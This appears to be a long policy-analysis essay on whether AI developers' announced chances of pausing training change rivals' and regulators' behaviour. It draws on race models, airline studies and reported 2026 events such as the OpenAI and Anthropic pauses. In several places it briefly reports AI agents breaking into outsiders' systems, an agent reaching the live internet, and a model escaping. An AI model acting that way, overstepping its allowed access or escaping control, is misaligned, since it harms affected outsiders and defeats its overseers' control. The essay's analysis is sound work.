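Announcing a low likelihood of pausing can start a race that neither developer wants. Suppose both developers have the stag-hunt payoffs, and each thinks the other is 80% likely to slow. Both would then slow and get 4. Now A publishes an estimate of 60%. B's belief falls below the 2/3 threshold, so B races. A can foresee this and races too, because it would get 0 from slowing alone and 2 from racing. Both end up with 2, even though A had said it would probably slow.

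A might try to avoid this by publishing a higher figure, but B has reason to doubt it. Even if A plans to race, it would prefer that B slow down, because A gets 3 from racing alone and only 2 if both race. A would therefore want B to believe "We will slow" whether or not it was true, so the statement fails the test that Farrell and Rabin discuss.

A yearly probability may also be the wrong number for a rival to use. In the earlier example, even a willing developer had only a 50% chance of pausing within the year, because a warning sign might not appear. A stag-hunt rival using that number would race even if it was sure of A's willingness. But if both companies can see the warning sign, B can wait for it and then judge how likely A is to pause. If A's 40% combined a 40% chance of the sign with a certain pause once it appeared, *p* rises to 100% when the sign appears, and B slows. If it combined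 an 80% chance of the sign with a 50% chance of pausing once it appeared, *p* rises only to 50%, and B races.

The real developers may be in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which everyone may be safer if the labs slow together, but any lab that slows alone risks defeat. The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter agreed that "intense competitive pressure" stopped any single lab from slowing. This description fits both games, because slowing alone is the worst outcome in each. It is a prisoner's dilemma only if a lab would rather keep racing when the others slow than slow with them. The letter doesn't show whether labs have that preference, because its signatories may value a slowdown more than their companies do.

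The game of Chicken models a developer that would rather fall behind than join an all-out race. Anthropic's public argument suggests the opposite preference, since it warned in June that slowing without global coordination could let the least cautious developers catch up.

### What race models say about information

An announcement about pausing can also reveal how capable the developer's models are. When OpenAI said it had paused in August because Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it told its rivals something about its progress. Researchers have used several formal models to study whether such knowledge makes a race more dangerous.

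*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's does, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

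The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, disaster is always least likely when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team in that position can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win the race or make its own victory more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, because its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge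 when the teams are less hostile and skill matters less, as the right-hand column shows.

In reality, the team with the highest score doesn't always win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore added luck to the race. In their model of two states, the chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

e^(*mkᵢ*) ÷ (e^(*mkᵢ*) + e^(*mkⱼ*))

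where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. If *m* is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52.5% chance of winning. If *m* is 6, it gives about 65%, and if *m* is 50, more than 99%.

In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m*, which measures how much a lead rather than luck decides the race, is above about 6. When *m* is high, a small lead nearly guarantees victory, so rivals who know they are close cut safety to get ahead. When it is lower, neither of two close rivals gains much by cutting safety, so both become more careful.

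Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples include a public claim that backfired. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up a race it seemed to be losing. But the US Air Force already believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the Americans sped up. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the race might not have happened if Soviet leaders had backed up their claims. They chose their examples to illustrate their model, so the examples don't test it. They also acknowledge that decisiveness is difficult to measure.

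Both models assume a single race with a single winner, a disaster that harms everyone equally, and no way to make agreements or punish rivals. AI developers compete in one release after another and can all sell their products at once. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax one of these assumptions by letting the loser's technology cause a disaster too, and both sides then take fewer precautions because a careful state can no longer secure its own safety. This version is closer to 2026, when agents from more than one company got into outsiders' systems.

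A more important limitation is that these models concern knowledge of rivals' capabilities, while an announced likelihood of pausing is mostly about intentions. The *Racing to the Precipice* model still suggests what a binding promise could achieve. If two teams know they are equally capable, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain. If Team A could bind itself to full safety, Team B could win by being only slightly less careful, so it would choose almost full safety too. Team A would lose the race, but with an enmity of 0.5 its payoff would be about 0.5 instead of 0.

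In the model, a rival becomes safer only if it is confident that the other team will not take advantage. Developer A's forecast that it might pause would not give rival B that confidence. Once B had become more careful, A could win by being slightly less careful than B, and B would expect this.

### What airlines did after talking about capacity

No study has measured how AI developers respond to each other's published intentions. The best comparison may be American airlines, whose executives spent years telling investors they would practise "capacity discipline", meaning they would limit the number of seats they offered. In 2015 the US Justice Department was investigating whether the big carriers were colluding to limit seats and keep fares high.

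Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2022), in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, tested whether airlines offered fewer seats when their executives talked about "capacity discipline". They collected transcripts of the quarterly calls that 11 airlines held with investors between late 2002 and 2016, and marked those in which executives mentioned capacity discipline or an equivalent idea. Legacy carriers, the older full-service airlines such as Delta and United, did so in 41% of their calls.

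They then counted the seats each airline offered on each route over the next three months. For routes with at least two legacy carriers, they compared the months after all of those carriers had spoken of discipline with other months. They controlled for lasting differences between routes, quarterly changes in each airline's business, and trends at each airport.

When all the legacy carriers on a route had talked, airlines offered 2.02% fewer seats, give or take about 1.2 percentage points. The reduction was 1.5% when the analysis also accounted for which airlines competed on the route. For scale, capacity changed by an average of 3.67% on comparable routes where the carriers had not all talked.

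Aryal and colleagues found that an airline that talked alone offered 1.72% more seats. If executives had simply been telling investors about cuts they would have made anyway, that airline should have offered fewer. The paper also found no reduction on routes with only one airline, or on routes where all but one of the legacy carriers had talked. An airline that stayed silent while all its legacy rivals talked did not cut its seats either.

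This pattern suggests that a lone announcement does little and that one silent competitor can be enough to prevent a joint cut. But after the legacy carriers had all talked, low-cost airlines apparently didn't rush to replace the seats those carriers cut. They offered 3.4% fewer seats on the routes they shared with legacy carriers, although the study didn't count what the low-cost airlines themselves said.

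The result also depends on how one defines a route. When Aryal and colleagues grouped all the airports in a city, they found no relationship between talk and seats. The relationship returned when they left out New York and Washington, which have three airports each. Airlines choose when to talk, so something else could have caused both the talk and the cuts. The researchers warn against treating their estimates as proof of collusion.

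AI developers would find it harder than airlines to hold back together. Airlines can all profit from offering fewer seats because fares rise, and they can see each other's schedules and add flights back within weeks if a competitor cheats. A developer can't see its rivals' training runs, and it may not be able to recover a lost lead. Antitrust law may also stop developers from coordinating openly. If public talk changed airline capacity by only about 2% under more favorable conditions, a published likelihood of pausing probably won't change AI rivals' behavior very much.

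### Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's August pause

Three times in 2026, one leading developer slowed down or called for slowing and others responded. The first was OpenAI's pause in August. A week after OpenAI announced it, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in the report were followed. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause.

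Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training. The pause had lasted several weeks and followed incidents reported in late July, so Anthropic may already have stopped some training when it said that a pause was unnecessary. The order of the announcements is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic first refused to follow OpenAI and later gave in.

Some people in the industry credited the employees' letter with both pauses. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely thought to work at OpenAI, asked in a post quoted by Nolan whether they were a "Pacing the frontier success story". The letter may have made it easier for the companies to pause, or at least to say they were pausing. But Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, and Anthropic pointed to its own incidents.

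Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions. In the stag hunt, a rival deciding whether to slow needs to believe already that A will slow, so a pause disclosed afterwards comes too late.

### The nine hours of September 12

The fastest set of replies came on Saturday, September 12, when the heads of three rival developers endorsed Amodei's first essay. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times, all in US Eastern Time:

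- At 10 a.m., Amodei published the essay.
- About an hour later, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, quoted it and wrote "Dario is right."
- At 12:30 p.m., Altman wrote that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier".
- At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", though the details needed work.

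Musk's reply is the best evidence that the essay changed what someone said, because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Altman was already considering a slowdown before the essay appeared. Curi, Mills and Fried had published *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) three days earlier. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September 11 Altman had also told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, although agreement could be difficult. The essay gave him an occasion to say publicly what he was already discussing inside the company.

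None of the three endorsements included a promise to stop anything. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman soon explained that pacing does not mean stopping, and backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards. Hassabis's reservation about the details also left Google free to decide later what it had agreed to.

The same night, David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace the frontier without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Eight days later OpenAI halted training of its most capable models, but the immediate cause was an agent that had reached the live internet. OpenAI had also paused in August in response to a security incident, before Amodei wrote his essay, so it might well have paused in September without it.

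Some evidence also suggests competition as usual. By September 11 OpenAI had launched Astra, the model whose development it had slowed a month earlier. Siddiqui reports that demand was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan in order to save computing power. The new model that Anthropic was considering that month was a response to OpenAI's success, so it doesn't show that Anthropic was taking advantage of a rival's pause.

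### The two essays of November 30

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on November 30, a few hours after Anthropic announced its training delay. They call for limits on superintelligence but also write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want the labs to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up.

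The essay comes close to endorsing pacing, but it doesn't announce a delay to match Anthropic's. Lotz describes OpenAI's proposals and recalls its September halt, but reports no new halt. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a comment that shares the essay's title, the blogger Downes (2026) called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh if the labs agree on thresholds, because a threshold with required safeguards could delay a model that wasn't ready. Until they agree, OpenAI has accepted no new limit on its own pace.

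In his November essay, Amodei explains why he expects rivals to follow a good example, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect.

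In the payoff table, being known for responsible practices would add to B's payoff from slowing, whatever A does. A bonus of 1 would lower the stag-hunt threshold from 2/3 to 1/3. In the prisoner's dilemma, B would not slow at any level of *p* unless the bonus were larger than 1. A reputation for responsible practices may therefore be enough to move a rival that is already inclined to slow, but a rival that gains a great deal from racing alone would need a much larger bonus.

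Amodei has a stake in this theory, and his evidence is his own experience of recruiting. Copying a safety practice is also much easier for a rival than stopping a training run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's attempt to stay at the front, which is meant to give its example more force, pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards higher safety standards. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz also notes that job candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts people.

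Anthropic's delay is a clearer test of whether rivals follow than anything earlier in the year, because no incident prompted it and the company announced it while it was still in progress. The delay does not affect Anthropic's current models, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, so a rival trying to exploit it would not gain customers immediately but could gain ground on the next generation. Five days after the announcement, it was too early to tell whether any rival had slowed down or sped up.

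### Replies or shared incidents?

The table separates what rivals said from what they did.

| What happened | What rivals said | What rivals did | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training in August | Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary | Anthropic disclosed its own pause around September 1 | Anthropic's incidents in July; the employees' letter |
| Amodei published his first essay on September 12 | Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it | OpenAI halted training on September 20 | An agent reached the live internet |
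| Anthropic announced a delay on November 30 | Altman and Brockman proposed limits | No matching delay reported by early December | Too early to tell |

Similar security failures explain the changes in conduct better than the announcements do. Each pause at OpenAI followed a security failure at OpenAI, and Anthropic's summer pause followed one at Anthropic. Both companies traced part of the problem to the environments they used for reinforcement learning. They therefore had similar reasons to stop similar work at about the same time, and weren't necessarily copying each other.

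An incident at one company could still influence others. Amodei named the Hugging Face incident as one of two reasons for his September essay, and wrote that every frontier developer should act as if it had happened to them. When a company announces that it is pausing, its rivals also learn that something went wrong, and they may check their own models. In that case the reason for the pause affects them more than its announced likelihood does. A rival could do much less with a stated 40% chance of pausing than with an account of how a model escaped.

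The endorsements are harder to explain by incidents alone. The Hugging Face breach became public on July 21, but the four companies' leaders didn't publicly agree until September 12. All of them were also under pressure from Washington, where members of Congress wanted action before the midterm elections. Even so, the three replies were plainly responses to Amodei's essay. They came within nine hours, and two named him while the third named the essay. They show that one developer's statement can quickly change what its rivals say in public, but the evidence that it changes how fast they train is much weaker.

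Better evidence would be a developer that had suffered no incident pausing soon after a rival announced a pause. Google DeepMind and SpaceX, whose leaders endorsed the essay, are the obvious candidates, but neither is known to have paused training since.

### Chinese developers

The American companies' agreement did not extend to China. None of the replies of September 12 came from a Chinese developer. The day after the endorsements, Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having "the same kind of we'd-better-stop moment". This is one American reporter's judgement over a single weekend, and it doesn't rule out private concern.

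In his September essay, Amodei wrote that if democratic countries slow down by more than the American lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. In November, in the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, he put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of it if Chinese developers kept going and the whole delay counted against the lead. The actual loss is probably far smaller if Lifland is right that the delay held back dangerous capabilities by only days. A year-long pause, however, could use up the entire lead.

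How a trailing developer would use a rival's pause depends partly on how hostile the competition is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when competing states use a technology before learning how to make it safe. In the model, if the competitors are only moderately hostile or the trailing state isn't very capable, that state holds back unless it catches up with the leader. By that logic, a short pause might not change Chinese developers' behaviour much, but one long enough for them to catch up could remove their reason to hold back.

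Governments may affect rivals' pace more than companies' announcements do. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed a White House agreement with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Both governments could use it to share the kind of warning sign that has led developers to pause, though the hotline itself doesn't slow anyone's training.

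## Do regulators and the public ease off?

Governments can make every developer in their territory slow down, which no company can do by making an announcement. But if voters and officials expect Developer A to stop voluntarily when its models become dangerous, they may see less need for a law that would force it to. Saying that it is likely to pause also suggests that something may go badly wrong, which could instead make people want a law more.

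### How voluntary restraint heads off a law

Companies forestall regulation when they restrain themselves just enough that people stop pressing for rules. The standard economic model of this comes from *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000). It rests on the fact that organising, campaigning and lobbying for a law take money and effort. If companies act first and do enough, the law would add too little to be worth fighting for.

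Suppose a law that slows AI development would be worth 10 to the public, and a campaign that was sure to win would cost 4. Without voluntary restraint, the public gains 6 by campaigning, so it campaigns. If the companies first offer restraint worth 6, the law would add only 4, which equals the cost of the campaign, so the public has no reason to campaign. The table repeats this invented example for other costs.

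| Cost of the campaign | Voluntary restraint that heads it off | Public's gain if it fights for the law instead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | None needed | It doesn't fight |

In the first three rows, the companies offer the public exactly what it would have gained from a campaign, so it ends up as well off as if it had won the law. The companies accept less restraint than the law would have imposed, and nobody spends anything on lobbying, so forestalling is harmless in this case. The public stays out of politics because the companies have made it better off, unlike a competitor that stays out of a market because the companies there have made entry less rewarding.

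The table also shows that people who find it hard to organise get very little. When a campaign costs 8, the companies can prevent it by doing a fifth of what the law would have required.

The public loses if it drops the campaign and the companies deliver less than they promised. If restraint that people valued at 6 turns out to be worth 3, they are 3 worse off than if they had campaigned. Once they notice, they campaign after all, because a law would add 7 at a cost of 4, but the law arrives late. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later model in the *Review of Economic Studies*, describes a similar trade-off, in which the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. Delay matters more if a technology could do irreversible harm.

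Maxwell and colleagues also studied toxic chemical emissions in the United States. They used membership in conservation groups as a measure of how likely regulation was, and found that companies released less when membership rose. This suggests that companies restrain themselves because they fear regulation. If a developer removed the threat of regulation by announcing a high likelihood of pausing, it would also remove one of its own reasons to pause.

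### Experiments on voluntary programmes

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether people press less for environmental rules when companies adopt voluntary programmes to limit the harm they do. They ran experiments on three groups that press for such rules: voters, activists and government officials. The Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, helped with the study of activists.

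Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation, and the effects were strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The result for activists is the most surprising, since they care most about the problem and might be expected to recognise a token effort. The result for officials matters most for AI, because officials write the rules.

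In a 2019 article for Stanford GSB, his business school, Malhotra suggested that stock exchanges' circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices fall too far, may have prevented a tax. A circuit breaker is close to a conditional pledge to pause, because the exchange publishes the trigger in advance, everyone can see when prices reach it, and nobody has to decide on the day whether to stop.

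Developer A's 40% forecast offers much less than this, because it doesn't commit the company to anything and comes from only one developer. The leaders of four American developers agreed in September that frontier development needs pacing. That was closer to the industry-wide programmes that had the strongest effects, but they didn't agree on any particular restraint.

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether AI companies' commitments reduce support for AI laws. The closest experiment is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether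 they were national or international.

People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first. They also preferred government control to self-regulation by companies, but by only about a quarter as much. That preference came from people in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. When the proposals concerned AI in the workplace, people across the seven countries had no clear preference between government control and self-regulation.

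These results don't rule out a voluntary pause forestalling regulation. Most people seem to care more about whether AI is safe than about who makes it safe, so a voluntary pause that looked safer than the available law might satisfy many of them. However, Lundgren and Tallberg didn't tell participants that a company had already made a promise, which is the information that changed people's minds in the environmental experiments.

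People's general view of business may also affect how they respond to such a promise. Kolcava and Bernauer (2021), in *Greening the Economy through Voluntary Private Sector Initiatives or Government Regulation?*, surveyed 1,677 Swiss adults about problems such as plastic packaging. Respondents who thought companies and the state generally work together were more supportive of self-regulation, while those who thought one obstructs the other tended to want either self-regulation or government intervention, but not both. The survey can't show which belief came first. If the pattern holds for AI, a high announced likelihood of pausing would reassure mainly people who already thought of developers as partners of the government.

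### Reassurance against alarm

The example of the campaign can include both effects of a high figure. Let *D* be what the law would be worth if the developer never paused, and *p* the public's estimate of the chance that it will. If a voluntary pause would do everything the law would, which is generous to the developer, then

what the law adds = *D* × (1 − *p*)

When *D* is 10 and the campaign costs 4, people give up the campaign only if they think a pause is at least 60% likely. In the earlier Bayesian example, Developer A's high figure raised the listener's estimate of a pause from 18.5% to 21% if the figure was cheap talk, and to 40% if publishing it was costly for developers that didn't mean it. Both estimates are below 60%, so the campaign would continue.

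The announcement may also raise *D*, because people who hear that a company expects to stop for safety reasons learn that it sees a serious danger. If the developer has given nothing up to back its figure, a rise in *D* of only 3 to 4% cancels the reassurance. If it has already made sacrifices, *D* has to rise by about 35%. Publishing a high figure without sacrifices is therefore likely to increase demand for a law, if it has any effect at all, while a developer that has already made them has a better chance of calming people.

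Lundgren and Tallberg's survey gives some support to the idea that alarm affects support for regulation more than reassurance does. People who thought AI was a high risk were more likely to want it regulated, while trust in technology companies had no significant association with support for regulation. These are correlations, so they don't show that alarming people would change their views, but they suggest that a company can't expect to reduce support for regulation simply by winning trust.

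### Congress and the White House

In September 2026, members of the US Congress were asking for more action on AI. Berkowitz reports that legislators were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep them in session to deal with the threat from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz made the forestalling argument that publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

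The dates don't support the conclusion that the developers' warnings had backfired. Axios was already covering Sanders's push on September 3 and the appeals to Johnson on September 11, before Amodei's first essay and his rivals' endorsements appeared on September 12. Congress might still have been reacting to the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed by the start of September. But it had also seen the hacking incidents that led to those pauses, and an election was less than two months away.

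The essay didn't lead officials to agree either. Two days later, White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that federal policymakers were still at odds over how to respond to the companies' warnings and the public outcry. In Britain, King Charles was expected to bring AI executives and government officials together to discuss principles for responsible development. China's foreign ministry accused the American companies of "fearmongering".

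Olson blamed the lack of quick action on distrust of the companies. In the forestalling model, distrust should make people want a law more, because they discount whatever the companies offer. In Washington it seems to have had the opposite effect. The companies were also proposing the rules, so officials and investors who distrusted their motives were suspicious of the legislation too. Olson thought self-regulation was becoming more likely, though he noted its mixed record in technology and called Meta's Oversight Board largely toothless.

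Two weeks later, on September 29, President Trump and the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its commitments are voluntary, but the administration already preferred voluntary measures, so the Accord may not show that companies forestalled legislation by offering something modest. An executive order in early June had set up a scheme in which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. According to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, earlier drafts of the order had considered a 90-day review and rules like those for approving medicines. The group says the order came two days before Anthropic's June post about slowing down, so the post can't have prompted the softening.

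The government has since made the Accord more demanding. On December 3 the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These commitments are still voluntary, but specific deadlines make it much easier to notice when a company breaks one.

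The Accord doesn't seem to have ended demand for a law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Voters had many reasons besides AI to vote as they did. Still, voluntary restraint had not quieted Congress by December.

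At least one developer doesn't appear to be trying to discourage Congress from regulating. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law based on five principles. It would make developers assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and slow the advance of the frontier as a whole. He described Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following this framework voluntarily. In the Maxwell model, a company does a little so that the government won't require a lot, but Amodei asked the government to require more than Anthropic was doing. He wanted the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model works on its successors, while Anthropic had adopted a wait of 14 days.

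This is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't oppose all regulation. It is weaker evidence that the company is acting in the public interest, because the law would also bind its rivals, and a company may welcome a restriction that burdens its competitors more.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. It is almost the reverse of forestalling regulation, since a company that wants to capture regulation needs it to exist. People who suspect a developer of either aim discount its talk of pausing, but a critic can't easily suspect both aims behind the same statement.

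In October 2025, long before the developers' statements of 2026, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture* traces the dispute to Anthropic's support for a California transparency law, which no other major AI company had publicly backed. Anthropic's Jack Clark replied that the company agreed with the administration in many areas and had set out its differences factually.

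The economic case for the charge is that large companies can afford to comply with rules that small ones can't. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, and Altman proposed an international forum that would certify countries and companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would struggle much more.

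Amodei answered his critics in August. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he wrote that some people in Silicon Valley think all regulation leads to capture, while people elsewhere see it as a check on corporate power. He called both views too simple because a rule's effect depends on its content. He added that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies".

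Amodei is right that the content of a proposed law matters. Critics can test whether Anthropic is seeking an advantage by checking whom its proposed law would bind and at what size of company the duties begin. A speed limit that applied only to the most capable models would hold back the leaders and let smaller companies catch up, so it would be a poor way to protect a lead. A limit that slowed everyone equally would keep the current leaders ahead, which is what Sacks and Gurley fear. Requiring a costly certificate for every model would favour the largest companies most.

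In his dare of September 12, Sacks also raised the possibility that the labs' call to slow down was "an election-season psyop", meaning psychological manipulation. The dare is a reasonable test of sincerity, because a lab gives up more by slowing down alone than by asking for a law, but it is not a fair test of whether a law is needed. Sacks can call the labs' proposals insincere if they don't slow down, and argue that a law is unnecessary if they do. A developer that sincerely believes competition stops it from slowing down alone would fail the test, even though competition is the main reason for having a law.

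Anthropic's steps of November 30 come closest to accepting the dare, since no incident forced them. But their estimated effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive is small, so Sacks can still say that the company hasn't done what it asks of everyone.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) also distrusts these proposals, but he thinks they would bring too little government, while Sacks thinks they would bring too much. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but argues that Anthropic's proposals all benefit Anthropic, that the company will revise them whenever they get in its way, and that it clearly puts its commercial ambitions before its concern, since it didn't delay going public.

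Karpf's best argument concerns embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the people around them, Karpf expects them to eventually apply for jobs at the company. If the company's funders pay them equally well, he argues, they aren't independent. He compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop its fraud.

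Amodei's November proposal would partly answer this by making embedded evaluators a legal requirement, but it doesn't settle who would pay them or whether a company could dismiss them. Anthropic had also given Karpf's side some support shortly before his article appeared, by showing that a company that chooses its own evaluators can leave one out. White reports that the company had decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing, which raised concerns about how far American companies would cooperate with foreign safety agencies.

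Many Americans share the critics' suspicion. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a poll of 1,690 US adults on June 18 and 19, two weeks after Anthropic's post about the option to pause. In the poll, 43% thought the rules that AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. 15% thought both motives counted equally, and the rest weren't sure.

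Despite this suspicion, 89% of respondents in the same poll supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% supported giving the federal government power to block a risky one. When the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% wanted the government to have the final say and 16% the company. The poll came before the summer's incidents, and people tend to support rules when a question mentions risk. Even so, it suggests that Americans would need a good deal of convincing before a developer's announced likelihood of pausing made them feel that a law was unnecessary.

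### Political backlash

Officials can also respond to a developer's talk of danger by treating that developer more harshly. Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that its public positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company listed investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas as possible consequences.

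The risk factor in the prospectus describes a conflict that had already begun. Trump had attacked Amodei personally in September, mocking him as a "perfect little angel". According to the filing, Anthropic's positions "have attracted" criticism from influential political figures. The filing also lists a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a court case over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. These disputes have several causes, so we can't conclude from them that talk of slowing down brought them about.

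The threat of backlash makes Anthropic's warnings somewhat more credible, because a company that cared only about its standing with the administration would have kept quiet. Anthropic told investors that it expected to keep speaking out. The threat may also discourage other developers from publishing an honest high figure. If the government punishes whoever admits the most danger, companies will stay silent regardless of how much danger they have to admit.

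Warnings about danger may also give more power to parts of the government that a developer didn't have in mind. The Internet Governance Project argues that Anthropic's account of AI risks encourages US officials to treat AI as a weapon in their competition with China. It cites the precedent of encryption, which the US government classified as a weapon in the 1970s and then tried for decades to keep out of civilian hands. On this view, a developer that announces a high likelihood of pausing might get secrecy and military control instead of the safety rules it had hoped for. The June executive order gives this concern some basis because it asked agencies to set the threshold for review through a classified process.

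### What a low figure does

Suppose Developer A announces a 5% chance of pausing instead of 40%. Legislators who wanted the company to restrain itself now know it probably won't pause, which seems to strengthen the case for requiring it to. But this holds only if the figure is low because the company would seldom pause after a warning sign, not because it thinks a warning sign is unlikely.

The reason a developer gives for being unlikely to pause may influence officials more than the likelihood it announces. If the developer says it can't stop because its American rivals would overtake it, the obvious remedy is a law that applies to all of them. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" made this argument when they asked the government to help build a way to slow down. If the developer says it can't stop because China wouldn't, an American law wouldn't solve the problem, and officials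 may conclude that a pause is unrealistic.

Sceptics already make that case. The Internet Governance Project argues that a moratorium would need every government and every company in the computer industry to comply, that each would have a strong incentive to defect, and that nobody could enforce it against a powerful country. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had beaten the then-current models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of one kind of programming, at roughly 40% lower cost. In September, White reported that China had no plans to slow its AI development. Results in one kind of programming are weak evidence of who leads overall, but a politician who opposes a pause could still cite them to ask why American companies should stop.

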